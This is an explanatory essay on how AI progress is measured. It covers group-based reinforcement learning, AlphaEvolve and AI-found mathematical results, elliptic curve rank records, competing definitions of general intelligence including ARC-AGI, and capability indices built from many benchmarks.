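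$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards, a measure of their spread. An attempt with the rarer outcome has a larger effect. If three of 16 attempts pass, the mean is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.39, so each pass gets an advantage of about +2.1 and each failure about −0.5. If 15 of the 16 pass, each pass gets only +0.26, while the one failure gets −3.9.

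The algorithm next adjusts the model's internal numbers, written together as $\theta$, to increase

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over problems and groups of attempts, $o_i$ is the text of attempt $i$, and $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens. $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the adjusted model gives token $t$ of that attempt, divided by the probability the model gave it when generating the attempt. Raising $\rho_{i,t}$ increases $J$ when the advantage is positive and decreases $J$ when it is negative, so training the model to increase $J$ makes it more likely to generate the text of successful attempts.

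The clip limits each step. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token in a successful attempt had a probability of 0.30, raising it above 0.36 does not increase the objective any further. The last term penalizes the model for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a saved copy of it. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' predictions differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Some developers leave this term out.

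Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a proof passes after two pages of pointless detours, training reinforces the detours along with the decisive step. This tends to even out over many attempts, because the detours also appear in failed ones, but it makes the method slow to learn from long pieces of work.

As with the 16 sorting programs, the algorithm can't improve the model using a group in which every attempt fails. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, about 15% of groups of 16 contain a success, compared with fewer than 2% if it solves the problem once in 1,000. Developers therefore need problems that the model can already solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

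Checker errors do more damage in training than in a search. If a checker passes 1% of wrong answers and the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, training reinforces about ten wrong attempts for every right one. Someone can recheck the one program that wins a search, but mistakes reinforced in training have already changed the network, and nobody can simply remove them.

### What the searches have found

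AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a faster way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices. Strassen's method for 2 × 2 matrices uses seven multiplications, so applying it twice to 4 × 4 matrices takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 49 had been the record for general number systems for more than half a century. An optimisation program found the new formulas after AlphaEvolve had made 15 successive changes to it.

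AlphaEvolve searched for a method that uses fewer multiplications, and the saving compounds when that method is applied to blocks within blocks. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices this way takes six levels, so it needs (48/49)<sup>6</sup> times as many multiplications as Strassen's method, or about 12% fewer. People then improved the result. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers, and *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduced the other operations, mostly additions, to 204. The 2026 paper doesn't claim that the method runs faster on a real computer, and leaves those experiments for later.

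The gains in Google's own systems are easier to interpret, because the score measured something close to what the company wanted. Google DeepMind reports that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. AlphaEvolve also sped up one operation used in training Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. That implies the operation took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even a large improvement to one measurable part can make a small difference to the whole. Since Gemini models also propose AlphaEvolve's changes, the system slightly sped up the training of the family of models it relies on, though this falls far short of an agent that rewrites itself.

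Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a 20% reduction in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. In work on electricity grids, the system raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.

Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. In one improvement, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions. In most of these problems, the answer is an object whose quality a program can measure. A theorem about all whole numbers, for example, can't be scored this way.

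General-purpose language models produced most of 2026's mathematical results. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding solutions to ten problems in August cost about $2,000 in tokens. In October, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 problems it had posed to its model. Each of the 372 took about three hours of computing on average. OpenAI described 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Within four days, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models.

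*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the broadest count. It ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the previous decade. The October release looks similar, with 78 counterexamples among 372 results, although the two counts overlap and so aren't independent evidence. A counterexample to a general claim is often just an object that a program can test, so a model could find one by making enough guesses. Since most of the AI results are not counterexamples, it seems that AI systems can now also produce long arguments in which each step depends on the last, and where random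 guessing would almost never succeed.

A count of solved problems is a weaker measure of how much mathematics has gained. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concludes that discovery in mathematics has probably sped up, but calls the rate of solving problems from existing lists a crude measure. Mathematicians had already judged those problems worth solving, often decades ago. The count leaves out the work of finding good new questions, for which there is no checker.

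### Where a good checker isn't enough

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Number theorists are especially interested in its rational points, whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. A line drawn through two of these points usually meets the curve at another. The rank is, roughly, the number of independent points you need to start with to reach all the rest in this way. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many rational points, and one of rank 2 has two families, neither of which you can reach from the other. Mathematicians don't know whether ranks have a limit, according to Bischoff's account in *Scientific American*.

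Finding a curve of high rank meets most of Wei's conditions for an ideal AI task. To show that a curve has rank at least 31, a person can list 31 independent points. A computer checks that each point satisfies the curve's equation, then calculates the regulator, a number that is zero if any of the points depends on the others. The public Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard publishes the points for each record, as in *curve #302*.

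Searching is much harder, because there is no practical way to compute the rank of every candidate. Quanta Magazine (2024) describes how the mathematician Noam Elkies sliced a surface to produce infinitely many curves, all with a rank of at least 17. A quick calculation then picked out the few among millions that seemed most likely to have an unusually high rank, and Elkies examined those one by one. This led to a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006. Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun later went back to the same surface with more computing power. Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) reports that in 2024 they found a curve with 29 independent points, 12 more than the guaranteed 17.

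AI sped this up considerably. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* credits Claude, working with Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell, with a curve of rank at least 30 on 20 August 2026 and one of rank at least 31 three days later. Bischoff notes in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and Howell know the field well but used a fairly simple prompt. In October, Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32, as theHigherGeometer (2026) announced. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists the curve's 32 points.

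Three steps in two months is fast progress when one step had taken 18 years, but the searches still relied on the technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. The rank gives a search very little guidance, since knowing that a curve has rank 31 doesn't tell you how to change the equation to reach 32. The quick calculation helps to choose among the curves on a given surface, but it can't help to find a better surface, which a higher record may require.

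This kind of search also can't determine whether ranks have a limit. Each new curve only raises the highest known rank, and a failed search could mean either that no curve of higher rank exists or that nobody has looked in the right place. Even the exact ranks of the record curves are known only if two unproved conjectures hold, because the listed points show only that the rank is at least 32. Settling whether ranks are bounded would take a proof about all elliptic curves. A proof assistant could check such a proof, but the leaderboard's score doesn't show how close anyone is to finding one.

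## Can general intelligence be defined as one number?

People who want to score general intelligence do not agree on what the score should mean, whereas everyone who searches for elliptic curves agrees on what rank means, even though rank does little to guide the search. Proposed definitions of general intelligence range from an average over every environment a computer could simulate to a checklist of ten human abilities, and each requires someone to decide how much weight to give different tasks.

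### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses a long list of psychologists' definitions into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards. In one example, two coins are tossed each round, and the agent gets a reward if it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an agent that notices can do better by changing its guess.

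To turn the definition into a number, they add up an agent's performance over all environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its universal intelligence.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
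- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A trillion coin tosses almost certainly don't.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Infinitely many environments can't all count equally in a finite sum, so some weighting is unavoidable. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58. They argue that because we regard 10 as the intelligent answer, a measure of intelligence should reward agents that expect simple patterns.

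The limit on total reward also affects how much early success counts relative to later success. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 a round from the start, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 a round and then earns 1.0 a round. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000, so which is better depends on when you stop counting. When the total is capped at 1, each environment has to give less and less reward as time goes on, and the way it spreads reward over time determines how much early success counts.

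The formula ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would earn a lot of reward at chess but very little anywhere else, so its score would be very low. A crude program that remembers which actions have earned reward would score higher. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score because it considers every environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

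Nobody can compute these scores exactly. To find an environment's complexity, you would have to run every shorter program to see whether it does the same job. Some of those programs never stop, and Turing proved that no algorithm can reliably identify them. Legg and Hutter accept this, and compare intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, which no finite set of tests can establish, but they can still use the definition to decide what to test for. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness built a practical test that draws programs at random to serve as environments and averages an agent's rewards over them.

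### Choosing the reference machine

The formula implicitly requires a choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs, just as a programmer building such a test has to choose a programming language. The shortest program for an environment depends on this choice. On a machine with a built-in chess command, for example, the program describing chess is very short.

Suppose there are only two environments, X and Y. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in X and 0.2 in Y, and agent B's is 0.4 in X and 0.8 in Y. If X takes 3 bits to describe and Y takes 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so A scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.119 and B scores 0.4/8 + 0.8/32 = 0.075. On a machine where X takes 5 bits and Y takes 3, B scores higher than A, although neither agent behaves any differently.

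| | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score if X has 3 bits and Y has 5 | Score if X has 5 bits and Y has 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.119** | 0.053 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.075 | **0.113** |

The choice of machine matters more for universal intelligence than for many other uses of complexity. Switching machines changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. This hardly matters for something a million bits long, but universal intelligence puts the complexity in an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

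Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an agent's score can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. They describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings nothing, and they pick a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. An agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and one that doesn't scores below 0.001. For any agent that a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close as you like to the maximum. AIXI gets the top score on the machine it was designed for, but can score close to zero on another.

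Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural. To rule them out, a defender of the measure would need a good definition of a natural machine, and nobody has one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive one from how easily machines can simulate one another, but the calculation has no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translation to some standard machine, but somebody would still have to choose the standard.

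Another criticism applies whichever machine defines simplicity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the preference for simple environments favours agents that do well in them, although almost all environments are complex. The real world is a single, complicated environment, and an agent with a lot of built-in knowledge of it can outperform AIXI there. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car, in which a passenger wouldn't want AIXI as the driver because it would start out knowing nothing about roads.

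### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems show why counting every possible task equally fails as a way to avoid favouring any. In the best-known one, from 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that if you average over all possible scoring functions on a finite set of candidates, every search method that never tries the same candidate twice does equally well.

The same thing happens with prediction. Suppose an agent sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and has to guess a third. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, 0 0 is followed by 0 as often as by 1. An agent that expects patterns to continue is therefore right half the time, and so is an agent that expects them to break or one that guesses at random.

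A measure of general intelligence therefore has to favour some tasks over others, because weighting all possible tasks equally would give every agent the same score. General intelligence may still be possible, and one system may still beat another at everything people care about, because almost all possible tasks are noise. For instance, fewer than one in 500,000 sequences of 100 binary digits can be described in 80 binary digits or fewer. Real tasks have far more structure, and a system that can find it has an advantage on all of them.

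The theorem doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure because the measure's weights aren't equal. But this helps only if simplicity is a good reason to give an environment more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Expecting simple patterns has worked very well in physics, which seems to me decent evidence for favouring simplicity in some form. But that success doesn't show which programming language to measure simplicity in, or that each extra bit should halve the weight.

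### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed a different kind of measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet objects to defining intelligence by performance alone, because a developer can buy performance at almost any task with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. Deep Blue played superb chess because its programmers understood chess. On Chollet's definition, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out an average over possible training histories, the formula is roughly

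$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\left[\text{value} \times \text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right].$$

Priors are the built-in information that helps the system with the task, and experience is the relevant information it receives while practising. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the practice leaves unexplained. If the simplest way to solve the practice problems also solves the test, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit for the task.

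Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both have priors of 0.2. One needs experience of 0.4, so its ratio is 0.6/0.6 = 1. The other needs 2.8, so its ratio is 0.6/3.0 = 0.2. On this task, the first system counts as five times as intelligent as the second.

Chollet defines all of these quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute them exactly either. The choice of reference machine matters less here, because a few extra bits barely change the ratio of two long program lengths. But somebody still has to choose which tasks to include and how much to value each.

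### ARC-AGI and its versions

Chollet also designed a test, now called ARC-AGI, which is meant to keep priors and experience roughly equal for everyone. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. The puzzles require only knowledge that people acquire very early, such as what an object is and how to count. Each puzzle uses a different rule, so practising on old puzzles should help only a little.

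The first version remained difficult for about five years. The best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, released a harder set of grid puzzles in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the winning contest score that year as 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the following year with 91.25% and that three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

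ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that have no instructions, so players have to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. People can solve all the games. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a different one.

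| Version | Released | What the solver does | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infers a rule from pairs of grids | About 20% (2020 contest) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with harder rules | 24% (2025 contest) | 91.25% (2026 contest) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Learns a game without instructions | Below 1% (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7) | Standard setup: 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2). Provider's setup: 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

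The two setups differ in what the model retains. In the standard one, which the Foundation uses to compare companies on equal terms, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The alternative turns on two settings, one that also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and one that condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. Faisal gives the newest scores, which still show large gaps. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 70.3% in the standard setup, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon gets 49.8% in one setup and 97.5% in the other.

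It is hard to say whether a score describes the language model or the whole system built around it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system Frieder built around an openly available language model, with separate agents that test candidate rules and keep files of what they have confirmed. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards, which Frieder attributes to many design choices rather than any single component. In Chollet's terms, the surrounding software is part of the system, and whatever its engineers knew about this kind of puzzle counts among the system's priors.

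### What the beaten versions say about the definition

Calculating intelligence by Chollet's definition requires dividing by priors and experience, and nobody knows how to measure either for a model that has trained on a large part of the internet. These scores leave out that division, so they don't refute the definition. The test's designers limited the value of practice by keeping the puzzles secret, but developers can still generate thousands of similar ones.

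In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on the benchmark's own puzzles, with the test answers hidden, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles, about half of o3's best score on a different set. But o3 was trained on vastly more text and on a large share of the public training puzzles. By Chollet's formula, Vakde's network might well be more intelligent than o3 on this task, though hardly anyone would call it closer to general intelligence. Its 7% score on ARC-AGI-2 suggests it could do little with harder puzzles.

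ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring efficiency because it records how many actions a player takes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so within a game it learned at least as efficiently as people do. Defenders of the definition can fairly argue that the model's earlier training should count too, but so should people's years of experience with games and objects, and nobody has measured either.

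The Foundation says the series measures the remaining gap between current AI and a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and it doesn't present any version as a final test. Chollet has suggested stopping when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. This makes the series useful for finding weaknesses, but each version is useful for less time than the one before. Scores on the third rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in about five months. The Foundation plans a fourth for early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas, but it may be difficult to come up with many that ordinary people find easy.

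### Ten human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they select ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score.

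| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

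The definition is more practical than the other two because people can carry out its tests. The tests also show where a model falls short. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, so it could solve a hard problem and remember nothing from it afterwards. Both models are well behind current ones, and their totals don't show how current models would score.

The most obvious objection is that the equal weights are a choice. If you leave out vision, hearing and speed, on the grounds that a blind or slow thinker can still be highly intelligent, GPT-5's score rises to 63%. If you multiply the ten scores instead of adding them, so that no strength can make up for a zero elsewhere, both models get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues defend equal weights as a way to reward breadth, but they warn against relying on the total, since a model could score 90% and still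 have a form of amnesia.

A broader defence applies to all three definitions. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that an exact replacement for a vague everyday concept can't be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory. For example, biologists stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower category was more useful to them. On this view, defining intelligence with equal weights is legitimate if the result is exact, reasonably close to what people already mean, and useful for discovering general laws. That answers the complaint that the weights are arbitrary, but the definition's supporters still have to show that their number predicts something.

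### Does a human template fit machines?

There is good evidence that a single number has some predictive value in people. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and he called the factor common to the tests *g*. Because of these correlations, a tester can leave out a few abilities without greatly changing how people rank.

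Machines may not follow the same pattern. GPT-5 does well in mathematics but forms no lasting memories, a combination few people have. A test may also measure something different in a machine than in a person. People struggle to repeat a long list of digits because human working memory is small, but a language model can copy the digits from its input. Researchers can look for a common factor in the models' own results, which is roughly what the capability indices in the next section do.

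Supporters of the human template can answer that it suits the question they are asking. If you want to know whether AI can replace people at their work, people are the natural standard. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, keep the human standard but drop the single number. They use 18 separate scales, and set the difficulty of a question by the share $p$ of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

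$$L = -\log_B p.$$

With $B = 10$, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2. Each scale has its own estimated value of $B$, so that a given level is equally rare in reasoning and in knowledge. On these scales, current models reach higher levels in knowledge than in other abilities.

This is more informative than comparing a model with "the average human", because that average often comes from graduate students or online volunteers. But nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues instead ask a language model to estimate how everyone would do, based on the results of the groups who took each test. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from some of its subgroups, and the errors were low. This is encouraging, but it can't confirm the estimates for people from groups that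 took none of the tests.

### Generality instead of intelligence

Some researchers would rather stop trying to measure intelligence. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that users need generality, meaning good and reliable performance over a broad range of tasks. They reject the common assumptions that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence and that a real underlying property explains success on those tasks.

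As evidence, they compare models' scores on the first two ARC-AGI versions with their ranking on LMArena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Models that did better on one often didn't do better on the other. This shows that a high ARC-AGI score is a poor guide to what people prefer, but not which measure is closer to intelligence, since people may prefer an answer for its style.

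They also imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains for all three sports and succeeds, while another trains for only two and fails at the third. The last looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. But here they assume the point in dispute. Human athletes differ in speed and coordination, which help in all three sports, and whether AI systems have anything comparable is an empirical question.

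Their basic measure of generality is a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks, $Q$:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)],$$

where $f_M(t)$ is how well model $M$ does on task $t$. This has the same form as universal intelligence. If $Q$ weights each environment in proportion to $2^{-K}$, the two measures give identical rankings. Moving from intelligence to generality removes the claim about a hidden property, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

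Dhar and colleagues note that an average can hide important differences, since one model may fail only on the hardest tasks and another only on trivial ones. They therefore add a second number, generality, defined as 1/S, where S measures how widely a model's successes are spread over levels of difficulty. With four levels of one task each, a model that solves the two easiest has S = 0.71 and a generality of 1.41. One that solves only the easiest and the hardest has S = 2.12 and a generality of 0.47, which fits its patchy abilities. But a model that solves all four has S = 2.24 and a generality of 0.45, the lowest of the three. Generality can describe how a model's successes are distributed across difficulty levels, but it can't rank models without the average.

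Dhar and colleagues defend generality by pointing out that evaluators can update their tasks as uses change, and need only a "diverse and representative sample" at the time of the test. This is practical for a company choosing a model for its own work, because the company knows what the sample should represent. But a hospital and a software firm would draw different samples, and could reasonably rank the same two models in opposite orders.

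## What does an index built from many benchmarks measure?

In practice, the hospital and the software firm would often agree about which model is better, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of them. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Benchmarks from different categories correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

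Human test scores follow the same pattern, which led Spearman to propose *g*. The pattern also makes it possible to build a capability index, a single number for each model estimated statistically from its scores on many benchmarks.

### What a common factor is

A common factor is a single quantity that accounts for the correlations between tests. If a statistician rescales every test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the simplest version is

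$$z_{mb} = \lambda_b\, g_m + e_{mb}.$$

Here $z_{mb}$ is model $m$'s score on test $b$, and $g_m$ is the model's value on the common factor. The loading $\lambda_b$ is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and $e_{mb}$ is the part of the score specific to the test. Two tests are related only through $g$, so their correlation is the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the observed correlations.

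A factor found this way need not come from a single ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that many unrelated abilities can produce the same correlations. Suppose there are ten such abilities, and each test draws equally on six of them. Two tests that share four abilities will correlate at 4/6, or 0.67, almost the same as Epoch AI's figure for benchmarks from different categories. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor in these tests, but only because the tests overlap.

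AI models' scores on different benchmarks may also correlate because a company with more money and computing power can improve its model at many separate things. Similarly, rich countries tend to have both better roads and better hospitals, even though building roads doesn't improve medical treatment. Epoch AI notes that correlations are also higher when benchmarks span many years with few results, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

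### What remains after the first component

Researchers disagree about how many factors underlie language models' test scores. In 2023, David Ilić found one general factor, while Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The answer depends partly on which models and tests are analysed. For example, if every test requires reasoning, no analysis of the scores can separate reasoning from other abilities.

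Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then further sums uncorrelated with it. The first component captured about half of the variance, similar to the 40–60% typical of human tests. All its weights were positive, and the largest were fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (science) to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (mathematics). A model therefore scores highly on this component by doing well on nearly all the benchmarks.

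The second component was barely larger than expected from random data. It gave positive weights to benchmarks for operating a computer and doing office tasks, and negative weights to some vision benchmarks and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised it as "Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

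Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce these results. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so anything that raises it helps with all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks the large sums developers spend on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, although training on that data could generalise well.

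Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of the five most similar models. This could make the models look more alike than they are and exaggerate the first, general component. A better test would be to give many models an unusual benchmark and see whether their scores follow the same pattern. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks would be unusual.

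The difference between the deep and contingent worlds matters most for skills that no benchmark covers. A model with a higher index should also be better at those skills in the deep world, but it may not be in the contingent world, because nobody has paid to improve them.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps a similar one for internal use. The ECI uses item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who sat different exams. An ordinary average treats every question as equally informative, whereas item response theory estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Jo and Wilson point out that two models with the same number of correct answers can therefore get different ability estimates. If each answers one question correctly,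 the higher estimate goes to the model whose question separates candidates more sharply.

The ECI treats each benchmark as if it were one question with a score between 0 and 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI score), $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. The table compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

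| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

For a model at 150 on WeirdML, for instance, the exponent is −0.08 × 4.6 = −0.37, which gives 59%. ARC-AGI is better at separating models near its difficulty, but WeirdML can separate models over a wider range.

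The next step is to join benchmarks that different models took. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1, and model Q scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, the easy benchmark's difficulty is 10 points below Q's capability and the hard one's is 10 points above. Model P scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so it is 10 points below Q. Model R scores 50% on the hard one, so it is 10 points above Q. So R is 20 points ahead of P, although they never took the same test.

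Real data are noisier, and the slopes are unknown too, so Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It uses a Bayesian method, starting with a wide range of possible values and favouring the combinations that make the observed scores most likely. The method also allows for noise, which is largest for scores near 50%. If the noise on a benchmark has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, the standard deviation is 6 points at 90%. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% reveal little about how strong or weak it is.

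The formula depends only on the differences between capabilities and difficulties, so its predictions stay the same if we add 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. An early version of the index gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, which differs from 150 only because the scale was different.

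### Where the newest models stand

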